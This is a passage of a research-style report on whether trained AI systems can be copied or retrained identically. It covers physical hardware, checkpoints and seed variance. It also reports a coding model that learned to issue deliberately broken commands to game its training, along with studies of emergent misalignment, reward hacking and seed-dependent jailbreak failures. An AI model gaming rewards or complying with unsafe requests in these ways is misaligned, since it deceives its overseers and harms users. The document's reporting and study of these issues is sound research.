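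Kleiner points out that "mortal" can be read in two ways. A mortal computation may be an ordinary computation with some details that the programmer doesn't know, in which case enough measurement would make it copyable, however difficult that was. Or it may be something that no digital computer carries out. We can't tell from Thompson's circuit which reading is right, since the simulation may have failed only because it left out a relevant property of the chip.

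Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, because some conscious animals presumably can't run programs. This may not follow, since an animal could carry out one particular computation without being able to perform the general set of instructions a programmer would use to build that computation.

### Networks made of light and of living cells

Photonic neural networks, which calculate with light, are among the most developed kinds of physical network. Light passes through a mesh of adjustable components on a chip, and their settings act as the weights. Whether anyone can copy such a network depends mostly on where it was trained.

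*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, reports that the dominant approach was to train digitally and then calibrate each device. The developer trains a model in software on an ordinary computer, then converts its weights into settings for the chip. Calibration is necessary because no chip matches its design exactly and because heat from one component disturbs its neighbours. *LuxIA* (2025) notes that copying the weights of a conventional network without allowing for such flaws makes the real device less accurate than the simulated one.

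A more careful method is to train a "digital twin", a software model that includes the behaviour of every component. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a twin for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The twin agreed to within 10⁻¹⁵ with a simulator of the hardware, so the trained settings could be transferred one for one. Because both were software, the result leaves open how much accuracy would be lost on a physical chip, or between one physical chip and another.

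The alternative is to train on the chip. In one technique that *Beyond Silicon* describes, light sent backwards through the output ports shows how sensitive the result is to each setting. These measurements automatically account for the chip's defects, which is why, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), this kind of training gives the highest accuracy. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) recommends learning on the device as a way to overcome variation between devices. Each chip can then learn to work despite its flaws, but it ends up with its own settings, which become less useful on other chips the more closely they fit its defects.

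*Metadevices that compute* (2026) suggests making disorder, noise and drift part of what the system learns, as well as correcting them after deployment. Drift is awkward for auditors because the device changes while its settings stay the same. Restoring the settings recorded on the day of an accident may therefore not reproduce that day's behaviour, even on the original chip.

When a direct copy fails, an engineer can use distillation, which means training a second device to give the same outputs as the first. Distillation aims only to match behaviour, so the second device may still respond differently to the input that caused the accident.

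Systems made of living neurons are even harder to copy. The Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022 that human and mouse neurons grown on a grid of electrodes had learned to play a simple version of Pong, and in 2025 it launched a commercial computer that contains human neurons. Anything such a culture learns is stored in its cells and the connections between them. Electrodes can record the cells' activity, but no one can measure the strength of every connection and reproduce them all in a second culture. The cells also keep changing, and eventually they die. An operator can save the software, the electrical stimulation and the recorded responses, but not the trained culture itself.

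### States that physics forbids anyone to copy

Better instruments might remove the practical obstacles described so far, but quantum mechanics adds one that no instrument can remove. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state 0, the state 1, or a combination written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. If α and β are real numbers, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β². The measurement yields a single bit and destroys the combination, so it reveals very little about α and β. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can turn a qubit in an arbitrary unknown state into two qubits that are both in that state.

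Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a machine could copy any qubit. Given 0 it would produce 00, and given 1 it would produce 11. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a combination of inputs must lead to the same combination of outputs. For α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ the machine would therefore have to produce

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two genuine copies would be in the state

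α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

The machine's output can match two genuine copies only if α or β is zero, meaning the qubit was already an ordinary 0 or 1. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the machine's qubits always agree when measured, while two genuine copies would disagree half the time.

The theorem covers only unknown states. As Aaronson notes, anyone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. Such a state is the opposite of the dice-rolled network, because it can be recreated from the preparation steps but not copied from the qubit alone.

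Aaronson uses the theorem to ask whether minds can be copied. If they can, he thinks, some strange questions become practical. If a traveller sent a complete brain scan to Mars and a machine there built a duplicate, someone would have to decide what to do with the original on Earth. A perfect predictor of a person's choices would also be hard to distinguish from a second instance of that person. If some essential part of a mind were an unknown quantum state, the puzzle about Mars would not arise in this form, because "teleporting" such a state to a distant place necessarily destroys the original.

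He says the puzzles are a reason to care whether brains can be copied, but no evidence that they can't. He doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, and thinks the evidence is overwhelming that it stores and processes information classically at the scale that most interests neuroscientists. But he considers it an unsolved scientific question whether microscopic quantum events, amplified by chaos, could make it impossible to copy a brain well enough to predict it, and he remains sceptical of his own proposal.

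One critic compared bringing the theorem into such debates to hiring a top lawyer to fight a parking ticket, since brains are hard to copy for many more mundane reasons. Aaronson answers that future technology might overcome any practical obstacle, so only a law of physics could settle the matter. This is a good answer if the question is what is possible in principle, but practical obstacles are enough to settle the matter for an auditor, who has to work with current tools.

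The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent today's AI models from being copied, because their weights are ordinary digits. That would be true even if every random number used in their training came from radioactive decay. Aaronson imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei, and finds it absurd that replacing the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation would take away the robot's free will. To be uncopyable, a system would have to keep part of its state in quantum form, not just use quantum chance.

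### Systems that keep learning in use

A digital system's earlier state can also be lost if the system changes before anyone copies it. If the system learns from its users, that state depends on conversations and events that will not happen again.

Many systems that seem to learn in use don't change their weights. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* distinguishes a system that stores memories, an agent that revises its own instructions, and a model whose weights are updated. An assistant that notes "this user prefers short answers" and rereads the note the next day behaves differently, but its network is the same. Everything it has learned in use is in text, often a few pages. A copy of the weights and the notes captures the system, provided someone saved the notes as they stood at the time in question.

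At least one commercial system in wide use does update its weights. The company Cursor makes software for programmers, including a coding model called Composer. In a post that Cursor dates to 26 March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
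3. Adjust all the weights accordingly.
4. Test the new version for signs that it has become worse.
5. Release it if the results are good.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users may encounter several versions in a day. Cursor reports that in a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Although Composer changes often, each version is a fixed checkpoint that Cursor can save, and the model doesn't change in the middle of a conversation.

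Saving each version matters because a fault can appear in one version and disappear in a later one. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer once learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. At another point, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. The company noticed both behaviours and changed the training. An investigator who received only the latest version would probably find neither, even if one of them had caused the harm. The investigator needs the version that was running when the harm occurred and a record of which version served which user.

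Recreating an old version without its checkpoint would be much harder. The users reacted to what one particular version had written, and they can't react to it afresh. Replaying the training would require an earlier checkpoint, a log of every prompt, answer and reward since then, the order of the batches, and exactly repeatable arithmetic. Keeping the checkpoints is simpler. A release every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. For a model with eight billion weights, they would take up 28 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. For a model with a trillion weights, they would take up about 3.5 petabytes, which would be expensive but which a large company could afford.

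Continuous learning would make the choice harder. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a Princeton research framework that trains a user's own model on live conversations while the model is in use. Suppose such a system makes a harmful mistake at 14:37 and the last checkpoint dates from noon. Somebody would have to start from that checkpoint and replay the inputs logged since then. More frequent checkpoints shorten the replay but take up more storage.

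Personal models make the problem larger because each one changes differently. If a provider gave each of a million users their own eight-billion-weight model, saving every model once would take 16 petabytes. Storing only the differences from a shared original could take much less space if the updates change few of the weights. OpenClaw-RL is a research tool, and Composer, which has one shared model for many users, is a better guide to commercial practice in 2026.

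### Sorting the cases

| Can anyone copy the system? | Systems | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Released language models with fixed weights; the digital masters of photonic networks | The weights or settings, and the software around them |
| Only if someone saves it in time | Composer's successive versions; models that train on live conversations; agents that keep notes | Dated checkpoints and notes, or an earlier checkpoint with a full log of inputs |
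| No | Thompson's circuit; analogue networks that depend on one device's flaws; cultures of living neurons; unknown quantum states | The original itself |

Systems can move between rows. Thompson's circuit would leave the bottom row if somebody evolved a version that worked on any chip of its type, and a photonic network with a digital master moves closer to that row the longer it trains on its own chip. Unknown quantum states are the only case where "no" means that no method can exist. For chips and neurons, it means that nobody has a practical method.

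Nearly all AI systems in use today belong in the first two rows. For systems in the bottom row, an auditor has only one specimen, and examining it may alter it. A culture of neurons can learn from the test signals, and a qubit loses its state when measured. Even Thompson's chip, which he could reset before every trial, would give its original outputs only within the right temperature range.

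## How differently models behave when training is repeated

If two training runs produce models with different weights but the same answers, losing one of the models hardly matters. Equal accuracy doesn't show that their answers are the same. Two classifiers that each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong can disagree on anywhere from 0 cases, if they make the same mistakes, to 200, if their mistakes don't overlap.

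Lower accuracy leaves more room for disagreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned once with seed 42 and once with seed 52. Both versions are 60% accurate, but their answers match in 20% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, that is the lowest possible agreement between two models with 60% accuracy.

### Sixty thousand runs of one recipe

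Some of the best evidence that repeated runs are nearly interchangeable comes from image recognition. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different random seeds, 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks were 94.42% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The most and least accurate runs were 1.4 points apart, which makes it look as though some seeds produce better networks.

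Jordan tested whether a lucky seed produces a better network by splitting the 10,000 test images into two halves. If it does, runs that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. But the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Each run gets a different selection of borderline images right. In one case, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. A run's score therefore behaves like the number of heads in a long series of weighted coin flips. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, which would remove this noise, accuracy would vary between runs by only 0.033 percentage points.

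For yes-or-no tasks, he derives that the variance between equally good runs is about *e*/2*n*, where *e* is the error rate and *n* is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 0.7 points, so a one-point gap between two runs is very weak evidence about which is better.

The formula depends on a regularity that other researchers had reported. Among images that 30% to 40% of independently trained networks call cats, about 30% to 40% really are cats. When this holds, two runs disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Suppose 80% of runs answer yes on a set of yes-or-no cases. Two runs picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The right answer is yes in 80% of these cases, where 20% of runs are wrong, and no in the other 20%, where 80% of runs are wrong. The average error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2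 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The two rates are equal for any other split as well.

For the two classifiers at the start, that means a disagreement rate of about 10%, the middle of the possible range. Summers and Dinneen's image networks fit the rule well, with error and disagreement rates both about 10%. A company could swap one such network for another without changing the error rate, but about one case in ten would get a different answer.

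This holds only if training is long enough. Jordan estimates that networks trained for four passes through the data have a true spread of 0.52 points, so the quality of a briefly trained network does depend on its seed.

### Averages and single answers in language models

A language model's average loss also changes little when training is repeated. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs, predict how far this loss will fall as the model grows, and they would be of little use if the loss depended heavily on the seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight runs with the same nominal seed, on models of up to 720 million weights, and the loss changed by at most 0.0029.

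Scores on individual tasks vary more between training runs than averages do. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of training for a model with 1.6 billion weights, using different text each time. Across three runs, the average score on ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one set of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Because the runs shared the first 90% of their training, this is a weaker test than repeating all of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch, using eight random seeds. Accuracy varied greatly on several benchmarks, even when only the initial weights differed, while a measure of average loss stayed fairly stable.

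van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 complete pre-training runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. On tasks where the models did better than guessing, accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size. Only two runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average. Both were of the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Their weights began to look unusual long before their scores dropped, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computation.

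Individual answers were much less stable than accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance gives 25% agreement, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same option about 63% of the time. These models are weak, though, and more accurate models have fewer wrong answers on which to differ.

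### Questions unlike the training data

Repeated training runs get similar average scores mainly when the test resembles the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

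On average, any two of the 100 models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. They disagreed on about 7%, less than half their error rate of 16%, so they agreed more than the rule from image recognition would suggest. This is probably because they all started from the same pre-trained BERT and inherited many of the same mistakes. All 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both will classify it as implied. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 runs. The standard test didn't reveal these differences because checking for shared words works well enough on it.

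According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that models that used grammar and models that matched words lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape. In this case, a barrier like those Frankle and colleagues measured did correspond to a difference in behaviour.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its name. A task is underspecified when several different solutions fit the training data and do equally well on the standard test, so chance determines which one training produces. Models with nearly equal accuracy can then differ in their measured biases as well as in individual predictions.

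Jordan found the same pattern in a milder form. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated their true spread at 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Among 50 such networks, at least two would probably differ by more than a point on sketches. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true spread was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. It therefore does make sense to train the larger version several times and keep the best.

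A lucky seed can matter for properties other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a mathematical proof can guarantee that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. On handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Some of the variation in robustness therefore comes from the networks themselves and not from the choice of test images, but how much depends on the data.

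### Different decisions for the same person

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal quality make different decisions about the same people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined, on eight datasets, every model whose error was within one percentage point of the best. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people would get a different decision from at least one of these models. On one dataset about violent reoffending, the share was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

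*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) explains that the method behind these figures takes each person and searches for a nearly optimal model that reverses that person's decision. The 53% therefore counts everyone whose decision could change under some acceptable model. A single competing model affects fewer people. In one case, the most discordant model the researchers could find changed the decision for 17% of people. Ordinary reruns that differ only in their seed will usually disagree less than that.

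Smaller differences can still be serious for those affected. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that slight variations in training led medical models to make different predictions for individual patients, though their overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. If a doctor or an official makes the final decision, the difference may not affect the patient or applicant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers studying such differences generally haven't checked whether it does.

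### Skills that only some runs learn

Language models seem to gain some skills suddenly once they reach a certain size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many of these jumps come from plotting a single run at each size. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had mostly failed, with few in between.

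The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trained only one model per size could get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and would see a sudden jump even though only the odds of success had changed. There was also a real threshold, since no model below a minimum size succeeded, but most runs still failed at the sizes where successes first appeared.

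Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by randomising part of the final layers of two small Qwen2.5 models and then continuing training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the training text consisted of multiple-choice questions, the runs of the model with half a billion weights fell into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its answers weren't in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format with every seed.

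The training losses of these 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, so no one could tell from the loss curves alone which runs had learned to answer the questions.

Larger models don't always behave more alike when training is repeated. In another test, six-layer models were individually more consistent than three-layer models but differed more from one another. These small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one based on grammar and the other on word order. The three-layer models mostly mixed the rules and scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most of the 80 six-layer models followed the grammatical rule perfectly, but some followed the wrong rule just as consistently and scored 0%.

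*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the internals of Pythia models in the five PolyPythias sizes, again with ten seeds each. It traces such jumps to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for a task, and that moment varies from run to run.

Chance can also affect whether a training method appears to help. One example is pre-pretraining, which trains a model on an artificial language, such as strings of matched brackets, before it sees any human text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran identical setups three times with models as small as 154 million weights, and in some setups the method helped in one run and hurt in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three random seeds with a model of three billion weights, and the direction of the effect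 on each category of practical task was the same in all three runs. The larger model may be more consistent, but three runs are few, and the study ran its other configurations only once because of the cost.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared training recipes using one run of each. When the researchers repeated a recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. Some of the differences they had reported were smaller than that variation, so they may have been due to chance.

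### Misalignment, harmful answers and reward hacking

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated questions, for example by expressing a wish to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Another AI model scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10, and they compared each model's scores with those of a version trained on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Most of the rest showed no effect with either seed.

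The three mixed results look random partly because each run was judged against a significance threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the score fell by 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.06 with the other, which was. The effect had the same direction in both runs of all three models. Two seeds show that the size of the effect varies, but they are too few to estimate by how much.

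The timing of misalignment also varied between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has learned most of the task, so stopping early can prevent it. One run of Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 of 40, but the other's last safe checkpoint was at step 12, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who used the first run to decide when to stop the second would have released a misaligned model.

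Other evidence suggests that the seed is only one of several causes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, looking for runs that learned it equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples, so chance may have fairly little effect there once the data and the original model are fixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

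Reported rates of misalignment also depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring threshold, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Two training runs with equal rates could therefore still have different faults.

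Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless general-purpose datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised the share substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap may come from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

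The pre-training run can have a more lasting effect than the seed of later training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion weights each. The pattern of safety failures correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pre-training run, but at only 0.811 between runs on the same data with different seeds. Keeping the same seed and data was not enough to reproduce the failures. In two reruns with the original seed, on other hardware and without fully deterministic arithmetic, the correlation between runs rose only to 0.844.

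In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to get high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when it will begin, and gives a range of times because repeated runs of the same recipe can start hacking at different steps. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, rounding alone greatly changed how often a model admitted failure, which suggests that the range could be wide for some traits.

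There is little direct evidence on reward hacking, though. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a method for preventing it, mostly with one seed per setting, and its software can give different results even with a fixed seed. The paper reports no hacking in the runs that used a learned approval signal, but those runs were short and the agents performed poorly, so the agents may not have learned enough to hack the reward.

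### Models that nobody trains twice

Developers rarely train their largest models twice, so nobody knows how much a second run of a frontier model would differ from the first. Chang and colleagues cite one set of ten runs of a model with seven billion weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours of high-end chip time. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned, has almost a hundred times as many weights.

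Researchers can repeat the fine-tuning of such a model, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, but every repetition starts from the same pre-trained weights. If safety failures depend as strongly on the pre-training run in large models as they did in the 150 small ones, these experiments underestimate how much a model retrained from scratch would differ.

The effect of model size is also unclear. Larger Qwen models learned the multiple-choice format more reliably, but larger grammar models split more sharply, and both outliers in PolyPythias were models of the largest size. Consistent emergent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion weights. A frontier model may reliably learn skills that a small model learns only with some seeds, but skills at the edge of its own ability seem the most likely to depend on chance.

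Repeating training a few times would provide little evidence about rare faults. If a fault appears in one run in 20, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it will appear in none of ten runs, and almost no developer could afford ten full runs.

### What another run can stand in for

A developer who retrained a lost model with the same recipe could expect nearly the same average loss and nearly the same accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, provided the training was long enough and stable. Large effects, such as a decline in safety after ordinary fine-tuning, would probably also go in the same direction. These properties are statistically reproducible, at least in the small and medium-sized models that researchers have trained repeatedly.

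A model's answers to borderline cases vary from one training run to the next, as do its performance on unfamiliar questions, its grasp of skills it has only just become able to learn, and its particular pattern of safety failures. The distribution of these results across many runs may still be reproducible. A second hundred BERTs would probably vary about as widely on the doctor and lawyer example as the first hundred, but their results wouldn't reveal how a particular lost copy had answered.

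Step 4 of the argument, that nobody can recreate the system, is therefore too strong if recreating it means matching its average performance. A new run can do that without any record of the old random choices. If recreating the system means matching its answers case by case, step 4 holds for most runs with incomplete records.

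## Explaining a model whose training cannot be repeated

Someone who asks why a bank's model turned down an applicant may want to know which details of the application the finished model used and how it used them to reach the refusal. Or they may want to know why training produced a model that works this way, for instance whether it would have approved the applicant if the bank had trained it without certain old loan records.

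Researchers can investigate how the finished model works from its weights alone. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on, because researchers can observe every part, run the network on any input and change anything inside it. The question about the loan records is harder, because it concerns a training run that never happened. To answer it, someone has to train the model again without the records or estimate the result.

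### Whether an explanation carries over to a retrained model

Experts can take a long time to work out how a network performs even a small task, so an explanation is much more useful if it also holds for other networks trained in the same way. According to the universality hypothesis, networks that learn similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several kinds of similarity. Two networks may give the same outputs, go through the same computational steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could catalogue mechanisms and look for them in each new model. Otherwise, they have to start again whenever a developer retrains.

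An early test used clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers had found a small network that did such sums by turning numbers into angles and adding them. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a "clock" with 59 numbers and found that some used another method, the "pizza algorithm".

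A pizza network also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3, this point is on the line through the centre from 15° to 195°. The halfway point for 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on. But for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross.

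The clock and pizza networks both reached perfect accuracy. The pizza networks did so by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with only three of its circles, it got 91.4% of sums right, while a clock network with three circles still got all of them right. Someone who had studied only the clock network would have been wrong about which sums the pizza network got wrong.

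Which method the network used depended mainly on its width and how much it relied on attention, though the initial weights could also have an effect. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about changing the recipe than about repeating it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single method. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one with the strongest combined support across the groups.

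Whether these networks are alike therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A scientist may want to know only the general method, but an investigator who needs to predict which inputs will cause trouble also has to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza version, and how it orders the numbers on each circle. McCracken and colleagues treat the choice of orders as random.

### Matching the parts of language models

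Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their seeds. A neuron is an internal unit of a network that produces a number, its activation, for each token. The researchers ran the models on 100 million tokens and searched for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best matches in the other models exceeded its correlation with random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5 on average.

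Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 met this standard, and about 4% of those in a small one. These universal neurons usually had a clear role, such as responding when the previous token contained a comma or when the text was about medicine. They also seem to matter more than their number suggests, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse. It also reports that over 80% of them remained universal later in training.

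The low share of universal neurons doesn't show that the models work differently. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two models could contain the same information but divide it differently among their neurons.

Results for larger parts of a model are more mixed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. It compares the original small GPT-2 with five models that differ from one another only in their random seeds. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate at completing sentences like "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben handed the bill to", where the answer is Ana. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the relevant information, while the original needed three heads. Under a stricter standard, some of the five also needed three.

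This difference may be less important than it looks. In one model, the number of heads needed under the stricter standard rose from two to three and then fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. A model close to the cut-off can cross it without a major change in how it works.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how different kinds of token affect a small language model as it trains. The maps from four seeds had very similar overall shapes, but a cluster of spacing tokens went through a stage that occurred with only two of the seeds. Such comparisons are still uncommon. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, says that most studies of circuits (groups of parts that together perform a task) examine a single model and often a single checkpoint. Researchers therefore usually don't know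 whether the same circuit would appear with another seed.

### When the explaining tool is unstable

Because neurons mix unrelated things, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This is a second, simpler network that learns from the activations of the model under study. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that is almost all zeros, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

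*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), ĥ = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

Here *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, and σ sets most entries of *z* to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to *h* as possible. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable thing, such as a percentage sign or an adverb of frequency. A feature's direction is the pattern it adds to ĥ when active.

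The autoencoder also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Two autoencoders trained on a Pythia model with 160 million weights shared 42% of their features. Two larger autoencoders trained on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

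The language model was the same every time, so all of this variation comes from the autoencoders. Some of the features found only once were easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder will miss features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Later work suggests that the features that fail to reappear are mostly minor. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all of them and 10% in almost none. The higher overlap may be partly due to smaller autoencoders and a looser definition of a match. The unstable features were active less often and tended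 to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

The unstable features had different directions in different runs, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. Similarly, if one surveyor measures a field along north and east and another along northeast and southeast, none of their axes match, but both can locate any point in the field. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, though they say it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

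Even after ten billion tokens of training, about 8% of features were still unstable. An older type of autoencoder was far more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Combining the features that recurred across many runs gave a more stable autoencoder with nearly the usual accuracy.

Repeating the analysis also helps check whether the features mean anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling could still produce high-scoring explanations for features, but few of those features reappeared with another seed.

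An investigator can repeat the autoencoder's training as often as the budget allows, because it requires only a copy of the model. The repeated runs also provide a baseline for comparing retrained models. Suppose that autoencoders trained on two retrained models share 40% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on just one of those models share only 42%, nearly all of the mismatch between the first two comes from the autoencoder training.

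### The effect of one training example

Training-data attribution tries to explain why training produced a particular model by estimating how the model would have behaved if its training data had been different. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect of a training example *z*:

effect of *z* = *m*(model trained on all the data) − *m*(model trained on all the data except *z*),

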